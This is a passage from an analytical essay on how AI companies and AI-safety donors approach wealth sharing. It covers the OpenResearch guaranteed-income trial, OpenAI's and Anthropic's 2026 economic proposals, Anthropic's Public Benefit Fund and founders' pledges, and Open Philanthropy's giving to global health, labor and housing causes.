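Altman also helped raise about $60 million, including $14 million of his own, for an experiment on what people do with a guaranteed income. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he had started, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with low or modest household incomes. Researchers randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. The other 2,000 received $50 a month and served as the comparison group.

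The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the results on work in 2024. People who got the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. In the first version of the paper, recipients' income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and didn't end up in better jobs. They also spent about $310 a month more, mainly on food, rent and transport. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the effect was gone by the second.

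These effects are modest, and both sides of the basic income debate can cite them. People who want to preserve employment can point to the lost working hours. Korinek and Juelfs would have little objection to that loss, since they favor phasing out work gradually once labor has lost most of its value.

The study is less informative about Altman's own scenario. Its participants could still find jobs, and they knew the money would stop after three years. A trial of a few thousand people also can't show how prices, wages or politics would change if everyone got a payment. Because donors supplied the money, the experiment didn't test the tax, which is the part that would cost the rich something. The study is still a good example of what Reich thinks foundations are for, which is running slow, expensive trials whose results the public can use or ignore.

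### OpenAI's 2026 proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund, taxes on returns from AI and on automated labor, and a four-day working week. Fortune (2026) describes the fund as nationally managed and "seeded in part by AI companies themselves". The fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens.

The fund resembles Altman's American Equity Fund, but Altman's essay gave a rate, a tax base and an estimated payment. OpenAI's proposal doesn't, so nobody can tell whether the company would give up 0.1% of its stock or 10%. The taxes are also vague. A tax on automated labor could fall mainly on OpenAI or mainly on the customers who replace their staff with its software, depending on who pays it and whether they can raise their prices. Employers in every industry would bear the cost of a shorter workweek if they kept weekly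 pay the same.

The OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of OpenAI, then committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption from AI and to test new ways of sharing the gains. That equals Manifund's estimate of the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026, so this funder isn't neglecting economic questions in favor of technical ones. But $250 million is less than 0.2 percent of what the foundation's shares were worth at the end of 2025.

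### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic published its own plan in June 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out what the US government should do at three levels of unemployment, which stood at 4.3 percent at the time:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants; looser occupational licensing; insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs; incentives for companies to keep and retrain staff; wider access to investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies |
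| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits; help for particular industries; relief for basic needs; incentives for companies to replace workers gradually |
| Unprecedented | New taxes, which might pay for a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shared ownership |

At every level, the government would also collect better data on AI and jobs and modernize the systems that pay benefits.

The investment accounts are a form of predistribution, because people would own capital before AI made it more valuable. Existing accounts of this kind can hold only index funds. Anthropic's proposal would let them hold stakes in AI companies, which could spread the gains but would also create new buyers for those companies' shares. If the accounts bought shares at the market price, the current owners would give up nothing.

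Anthropic lists new taxes last and admits it is least certain about that scenario. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a little more specific in an essay published the same day. He suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026).

Waiting for mass unemployment has two drawbacks. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that voters may have lost much of their leverage by then. Wages could also fall, as they did in the doubling economy described earlier, while everyone stays in work. Anthropic accepts the second point and says governments should also watch wages and labor's share of national income, but it doesn't say what level of either would trigger the taxes.

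### Anthropic's research fund and fellowship

Anthropic committed $350 million alongside the framework, $200 million of it for economic research. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, covers much of what the critics say donors neglect. Researchers could apply for money to:

- compare AI systems that workers helped to design with systems that management imposed
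- run long trials of an unconditional income large enough to live on
- test investment accounts, shared ownership and dividends for people who live near data centers
- compare taxes on profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, and find out who really pays them
- offer guaranteed public jobs to people who have lost theirs

The income trials would fill one of the gaps in the OpenResearch study because they are meant for a world where people go without work for long periods. Anthropic wants researchers to measure family stability and civic participation as well as hours worked.

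This is far more than AI safety donors have spent on the subject. Anthropic's fund is nearly 1,400 times as large as the Future of Life Institute's two 2015 grants on work and redistribution. It is also larger than Coefficient's total spending on technical safety research in 2025, though Anthropic will presumably spread its money over several years.

The fund mostly makes grants of $5 million to $30 million, so it may support as few as seven projects. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field trials can apply. A union without a research arm would have to find an academic partner, although its members could help design the AI system that the partner tests. Some of the most important questions also don't suit experiments. Researchers can give an income to one group and not another, but they can't easily tax computing power in only half the country. Anthropic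 hasn't promised to support whichever tax comes out best.

The other $150 million pays for the Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career people in nonprofits. Anthropic pays the fellows and gives at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each and free credits for its chatbot, according to Fortune (2026). The cash grants therefore total at least $4 million. Both sides benefit, since the nonprofits get useful help and Anthropic gets 400 organizations that have learned to use its product.

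### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic made a much larger commitment on October 18, 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promised 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, "subject to stockholder approval", with more to follow as the company grew. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic gave labor market disruption as an example of a problem that might need "bolder approaches", but it didn't promise payments to workers who lose their jobs.

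The shares were in the fund within eight days. Anthropic's registration statement, filed on October 26, described the 846.8 million shares as already contributed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Stockholders had therefore almost certainly approved the gift by then, although neither Lichtenberg nor later coverage of the final prospectus mentions a vote. People who bought shares when Anthropic listed in November had no say in the gift.

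At the listing price of $83, the shares were worth about $70.3 billion. If the fund sold them all and distributed the proceeds once, each person in the United States would receive about $207. The windfall clause has produced nothing comparable. Altman's tax would have taken the same 5 percent from Anthropic in two years and continued after that.

#### How the fund could grow

The final prospectus, as summarized in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), lets the board add up to 2 percent of the company's shares each time the share price passes a milestone. The first milestone is 50 percent above the listing price, or $124.50, and each later one is 50 percent above the one before. A milestone counts only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days.

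A tenfold rise in the share price would pass five milestones. If the board made the full addition each time and the fund kept all its shares, the fund would own about 15 percent of the company. Its stake grows with Anthropic's success, as in a windfall clause, but the board is free to add nothing at any milestone.

#### Who decides where the money goes

Anthropic's board makes decisions about the fund for now. Once the board approves separate rules for the fund, four managers will take over: co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah runs a global health charity and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. None of the four represents the public or the workers the fund might help.

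Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it could choose freely among forms of giving. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The structure removes some outside checks. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, but this fund doesn't. Two attorneys general could intervene when OpenAI restructured because a charity's assets were at stake, but they would probably have less power over an Anthropic subsidiary.

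The fund has no influence over Anthropic either, because its shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The existing trustees choose new trustees. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

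#### The founders' pledges

Anthropic says about 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good. So far it has put 5 percent into the fund and, according to 日本時事新聞, issued about 59 million more shares, or roughly a third of 1 percent, to match employees' donations in 2026. The seven founders, who own roughly 10 percent of the company, have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, or about 8 percent of all shares. Most of the remainder comes from employees' pledges and the shares Anthropic adds to match them. The matching shares cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

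The founders' promise is therefore larger than the fund, but the prospectus describes it as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. Each founder will choose when to give and to whom. If they keep their word, they could become some of the largest donors in AI safety, and what donors neglect would then depend heavily on seven people whose wealth comes from a frontier AI company.

### Musk's shares and public ownership

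The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk said that in 2027 he would give every child in America one of his shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI company that makes the chatbot Grok. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, valued the gift at nearly $11 billion. According to ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026), each child would get about $150, and Musk wrote that the gift would be "the first of many". Musk has also called for the federal government to send "universal high income" checks.

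In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take a stake in AI companies and pay people $1,000 a year from it, Fortune reported. Altman had recently met him to discuss a plan in which AI companies' stock would go into a public wealth fund. Sanders's proposal is close to OpenAI's own, and the two may differ mainly in how much stock the companies would hand over and whether they could refuse.

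The payment would cost $340 billion a year if all of the roughly 340 million people in the country received $1,000. To cover that, a fund that paid out 4 percent of its value annually would have to hold $8.5 trillion, about six times Anthropic's total value at its listing price. Either AI companies would have to grow several times over, or the government would need other assets or tax revenue as well.

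Unlike the private gifts, public ownership could also change what the companies do. If the government's shares carried votes, elected officials could oppose a product or demand that a company slow its layoffs. They could also use those votes to reward allies, or resist safety rules that would lower the value of the fund. Jacobin's objection that public ownership would leave AI a weapon against labor is strongest when the public depends on AI profits for its yearly check.

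### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who pays | Who decides | Is it binding? | When it pays | Does it change control of the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's tax, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | Congress | Only if enacted | Every year | Slowly, if the shares carry votes |
| OpenResearch study | Altman and other donors | Researchers | Completed | 2020 to 2023 | No |
| OpenAI's proposals, 2026 | AI companies and other taxpayers | Congress | Only if enacted | Not stated | Only if the wealth fund gets votes |
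| OpenAI Foundation's economic grants, $250m | The foundation | Its directors | A public commitment | From 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Taxpayers; Anthropic offers to help | Congress | Only if enacted | As unemployment rises | Not in the first two scenarios; unclear in the third |
| Anthropic's research fund and fellowship, $350m | Anthropic | Anthropic | A public commitment | From 2026 | No |
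| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's shareholders | The board, then four managers | The first 5% has moved; additions are optional | No date | No |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | The founders | Each founder | No | No date | No; their special voting share is separate |
| Musk's shares for children | Musk | Musk | No | 2027 | No |
| Sanders's public stake | AI companies, through their stock | Congress | Only if enacted | Every year | Yes, if the stake carries votes |

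The plans that would bind the rich all need an act of Congress, and none has become law. The plans that companies and founders can carry out alone leave them in charge of both the company and the gift. Giridharadas would expect this pattern, but a company can't pass a tax by itself, so it proves little that the binding plans need Congress and haven't become law.

### Reputation and real cost

In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai (2026) calls the Anthropic and Musk gifts "a form of reputation management" by companies that expect large parts of the public to hate them. The timing of Anthropic's plans supports this. It filed a confidential draft for its stock market listing on June 1, published its economic framework nine days later, and announced its public-benefit fund eight days before it made the filing public. In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*,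 Rao (2026) places the gift in the context of a record-breaking listing and growing public hostility to AI.

The timing also has an innocent explanation. A private company needs consent from fewer owners, and people who buy shares knowing about a gift can't complain that someone took their money. Timing doesn't explain the other plans well either. Altman proposed his tax years before OpenAI moved toward a listing, and SpaceX shares were already trading when Musk made his promise.

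Amodei has supplied better evidence of self-interest. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios, he urged the very rich to back a well-designed tax on AI fortunes, warning that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". This is an explicit win-win argument, because he recommends a tax that the taxpayers helped to design over one imposed on them. He also concedes that the public can force a tax, and an executive who thinks so has a selfish reason to back one that really costs him money.

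Amodei's own proposal would cost the founders less if they gave more of their shares to charity. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the listing price. Raising the capital gains tax by ten percentage points would cost a founder who sold everything about $2 billion. But Americans generally owe no capital gains tax on shares they donate to charity, so a founder who gave away 80 percent and sold the rest would pay about $400 million more, and could still choose where the donated 80 percent went.

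A tax on AI companies would cost more in total but would hurt each company less than a gift of the same size, because its competitors would have to pay too. Anthropic's competitors don't have to match its $70 billion gift, so the gift is better evidence than a call for taxes that Anthropic will accept a cost, even if the company also wanted the goodwill.

Neither shows that Anthropic would accept a loss of control. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. For taxes, that test would be a bill that sets a specific rate. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have already funded rival campaigns over AI rules. If either company spent a comparable amount supporting a specific tax on itself, that would be hard to explain as public relations.

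The gifts could also make such a bill less likely to pass. After Anthropic published its framework, President Trump said he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public", and predicted it would be very popular. A legislator who wants to avoid a fight over taxes could point to $70 billion in donated shares as proof that the companies are already doing their part.

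## What the same donors fund outside AI

Moskovitz and Tuna fund far more than AI safety. If a dislike of redistribution explains why their AI grants leave out wages and taxes, it should show in the rest of their giving too, but mostly it doesn't. They have promised billions of dollars to programs for very poor people, and for about seven years their foundation supported a campaign in which unions and community groups protested at the US central bank.

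### The GiveWell commitments

The charity evaluator GiveWell looks for programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year to $1 billion, roughly what it expects to commit to AI safety that year. On November 30 Coefficient and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion, bringing the total for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion. Of the new money, $1.5 billion will pay for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027 and $2 billion for work on malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

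Most of this funding is still only pledged. By the end of November 2026, Coefficient had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth $373.4 million. One grant of $62.6 million pays for more than 16 million mosquito nets in Nigeria.

Reid expects other donors to give much more to global health soon, so it makes sense to spend now, while saving a life costs less. The grantees also need time to hire staff and expand. This level of giving may not continue, since Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the increase as a "one-off surge" from Good Ventures.

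This money goes from two very rich people to some of the poorest in the world, though mostly as nets, medicines and vaccines rather than income. The donors also chose to give it, whereas a tax would have been compulsory. Generosity alone doesn't refute Giridharadas, but people who give away billions are unlikely to be steering AI safety just to keep those billions. A more plausible selfish motive is the wish to decide where the money goes, and the GiveWell commitments fit that motive fairly well. Coefficient will give up some control over the malaria money by letting GiveWell choose the grantees, but that control will pass to another group of experts rather than to the public.

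### Workers, prisoners and tenants

Open Philanthropy began choosing causes in US policy in 2014. These are its main programs that affect workers or people with little power, along with the growth fund that later absorbed the housing work:

| Program | Money | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice reform | Over $130m in six years, then about $50m to make it independent | Left in November 2021 |
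| Full employment | Over $26m, including later grants in Europe | US work wound down from 2021 |
| Housing supply | Almost $27m from 2015 to early 2025 | Joined the growth fund |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | At least $120m over three years | Began in March 2025 |

#### The Fed Up campaign

The full-employment program included Fed Up, a campaign that the Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive advocacy group, ran with unions, think tanks and community organizations. The campaign pushed the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates low for longer, so that more people could find work, and to give the public more say in who runs its regional banks. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants for the campaign, totaling $6.1 million. The first was made in 2014, and the last was for $500,000. In 2015 the foundation paid about two-thirds of the campaign's budget.

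According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2016)*, Fed Up campaigners protested at seven regional Federal Reserve banks in 2015 and took about 100 people to the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They also met 10 of the 12 regional presidents. The Federal Reserve set up a council to hear from community representatives, and the grantmakers thought it very likely that Fed Up was responsible.

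Open Philanthropy still considered the grant unusually risky. It doubted the campaign would change interest rates, but it thought an extra point of unemployment did much more harm than an extra point of inflation, so even a small chance of success seemed worth funding. By 2018 the job market had improved and Open Philanthropy was less sure that rates should stay low. It kept funding the campaign because it expected the work to be most useful in the next recession.

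That recession came in 2020, and the recovery was fast. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger say the American grants were ended because of the recovery. Open Philanthropy also recorded final grants to its European grantees, so the work there seems to have ended later.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, argues that the 2021 grants contributed to overly loose policy and high inflation, and points out that real wages fell. If the post is right, the foundation hurt some of the workers it meant to help. But a few million dollars probably made little difference to national policy, and a misjudgment about inflation would not be evidence of hostility to workers.

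The campaign is evidence against the idea that these donors won't fund labor organizing or public influence over a powerful institution. It is weaker evidence that they will accept a financial cost to themselves. Low interest rates can tighten the job market, which lets employees demand higher pay, but they also tend to push up share prices, and most of Moskovitz's wealth came from shares.

#### Criminal justice and housing

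Criminal justice reform got about five times as much money as full employment. In 2021 the reform program became an independent organization, Just Impact, which aims to build the power of people directly affected by prisons. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) praised the team's work but said that global health charities could do more good per dollar. A later Open Philanthropy record lists the starting grant as $52 million over three and a half years.

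Some critics close to effective altruism thought Open Philanthropy had given too much to criminal justice reform. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) suggests that too little attention to numbers led to comparatively weak grants. Left-wing critics of AI safety would be more likely to object that Open Philanthropy stopped funding the cause.

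The housing grants went to groups that want cities to allow more homes. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) credits one grantee, Open New York, with helping to pass a zoning reform that the city expects to produce 80,000 more homes over 15 years. More homes should hold down rents, which helps tenants, including people on low incomes, at the expense of landlords. The new housing also helps builders and employers in expensive cities.

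The growth fund took over this work in 2025. Good Ventures provided $60 million, and other donors, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, provided the rest. The fund's founders blame much scarcity on regulation and want faster science, more building and fewer permit requirements. Of the programs considered here, the fund fits the win-win argument best, because the public can gain from growth without the donors paying more tax or giving up any control.

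Open Philanthropy said the fund might support limits on non-competes, which are contract terms that stop people from leaving to work for a competitor. Such limits are less favorable to employers than the other subjects on the fund's list, because they would give employees more bargaining power over pay. But California, where Facebook and Moskovitz's later company, Asana, developed, already refuses to enforce most non-competes, so a national limit would change little for companies like these.

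### The arithmetic behind the exits

The criminal justice program lost out to a calculation about whom a dollar helps most. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, published in 2019, assumes that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing. An extra dollar is then worth

1 ÷ (the income of the person who gets it).

The average American had about $34,000 a year, and people who received cash from the charity GiveDirectly had about $290. After overhead, the money needed to double one average American's income for a year could double the incomes of about 106 recipients. A $1 million grant for US policy therefore had to bring average Americans at least $100 million in benefits to do as much good as giving the money to the very poor.

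By 2019 GiveWell was finding programs it thought were 5 to 15 times as good as cash. This raised the target for the same $1 million grant to about $1 billion. Open Philanthropy looked at 33 of its largest grants in US policy and science for which staff had made rough estimates beforehand. All 33 had met the old standard, but only eight met the new one.

A test like this favors the poor, but it can still lead a foundation to drop American workers, because a warehouse worker on $34,000 has a far weaker claim on its money than a Kenyan farmer on $290. The staff were skeptical that people owe more to their fellow citizens, a view many unions and voters would defend. So a donor could neglect American labor because of a very demanding egalitarianism.

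The arithmetic doesn't rule out campaigns to tax the rich, either. Suppose a $1 million campaign has one chance in 1,000 of winning a tax that moves $100 billion a year from billionaires to Americans on half the average income. Each dollar counts about double for the people who get it, and the billionaires' loss hardly counts. One year of the tax would be worth about $200 million in expectation, enough to meet the old standard but not the new one. Ten years would meet both. The result depends mostly on the estimated odds of winning, which a billionaire's staff might set too low without noticing.

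Open Philanthropy spent less on immigration than on housing or full employment, because staff saw no realistic way to make large increases in immigration politically possible. Self-interested donors would be expected to fund it generously, since technology companies like to hire abroad. Karnofsky and Berger did not plan to expand the general US work, but they wanted to explore immigration by scientists and engineers, which is also the kind that technology companies most want.

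### Charity and structural change

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of giving well before critics of AI safety did. In 2015 Amia Srinivasan reviewed *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, for the London Review of Books. In the passage reproduced in e-flux's *Stop the robot apocalypse*, Srinivasan complains that the book avoids diagnosing the causes of global inequality and uses the word "oppression" only once. Srinivasan also objects more broadly that effective altruists ask what one person should do with spare money and leave the institutions that produced the inequality as they are.

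Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who later joined DeepMind, made a more detailed case in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017). He argued that people who try to do the most good in total may pass over the very worst off, who are often the hardest to help, and that a preference for strong evidence favors programs that researchers can test in trials over political change, which they usually can't test that way. He also thought effective altruists gave too little weight to whether poor people have a say in the programs meant for them.

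In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018), Brian Berkey replied that if changing institutions would do more good than charity, effective altruists are already committed to supporting it, and the dispute is about facts. If it would do less good, the critics have to explain why anyone should prefer it when people would go without help as a result. Berkey thinks no version of the objection is both plausible and in conflict with effective altruism.

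Srinivasan's objection applies to the mosquito nets, which prevent deaths without changing the reasons Nigerian families can't afford protection. Gabriel's worry about the worst off applies less well, because one recent GiveWell grant pays to find and vaccinate children in a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo who have never had a dose.

Berkey's reply is strong for housing, where the foundation paid activists to change the law, found the results "well above our bar" and spent more. It also explains the exit from criminal justice, if the estimates are reliable. But the staff admitted that the estimates were "exceedingly rough" and that program officers made them for grants they already favored. The comparison with bed nets may still be right, but it is weak evidence that institutional reform was fairly rejected.

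Fed Up shows a deeper problem with the reply. The grantmakers thought more public involvement in choosing Federal Reserve officials was more clearly good than lower interest rates, and easier to achieve. They supported it as a matter of fair procedure, but had little sense of its humanitarian value and saw no large direct effect on people's welfare. When staff later compared programs by dollars of benefit, a gain in democracy would have added almost nothing to the total, because nobody could put a dollar value on it. Berkey could answer that effective altruists are free to value democracy for its own sake. Alice Crary would doubt that the method is so neutral. Crary's earlier essay *Against 'Effective Altruism'* rejects the claim that the movement has no theoretical commitments, and counts Open Philanthropy among the groups that put its ideas into practice.

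Coefficient Giving's June 2026 funding call on global health and AI, worth $10 million to $30 million, comes closest to satisfying both sides. Besides the work on jobs and cash transfers described earlier, Coefficient suggested studying how weak governments could tax income from capital and designing an international institution to bring AI's benefits to the poor. It also suggested helping poorer countries find a new route to growth if AI takes over the call-center and software work they had counted on.

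These are structural questions, and staff trained in cost-effectiveness chose them, as Berkey would predict. Srinivasan could point out that even the maximum of $30 million is less than 1 percent of the GiveWell commitments. Applicants also have to show how the research would measurably improve people's lives, so the preference that worries Gabriel remains.

### Reforms that would limit the donors' own power

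A wealth tax may hardly change how donors live if they already plan to give away most of their fortune, but it takes away their choice of what the taxed money buys. By Coefficient's own arithmetic, the money could also do less good if a government spent it on average Americans instead of on fighting malaria. Such donors could oppose the tax out of concern for the poor, attachment to their own influence, or both, and generous giving is consistent with all three.

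A better test would be whether the donors fund reforms that would reduce this influence, such as higher taxes on great fortunes, tighter rules for foundations or limits on political donations. None of the programs described here had that purpose. The full-employment program gave at least $1.25 million to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that has close ties to unions and favors higher taxes on the rich. But those grants paid for research on recessions and jobs, not for campaigns to raise taxes, so they show only that the donors will work with people who want to tax them more.

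Coefficient does see a danger in its own size. In September 2026 it said it wanted global health to become "less dependent on any single funder, including us", partly to reduce groupthink. Its remedy is to attract more large donors and start new funds they can support. This would spread power among more philanthropists, but Reich and Saunders-Hastings would note that voters still couldn't remove any of them.

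The other AI safety donors are much harder to check this way. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gives only a small part of its money to causes other than AI. Moskovitz and Tuna's record with unions and malaria charities can't show how Tallinn, Buterin or the founders of Anthropic would respond to a proposal to tax them.
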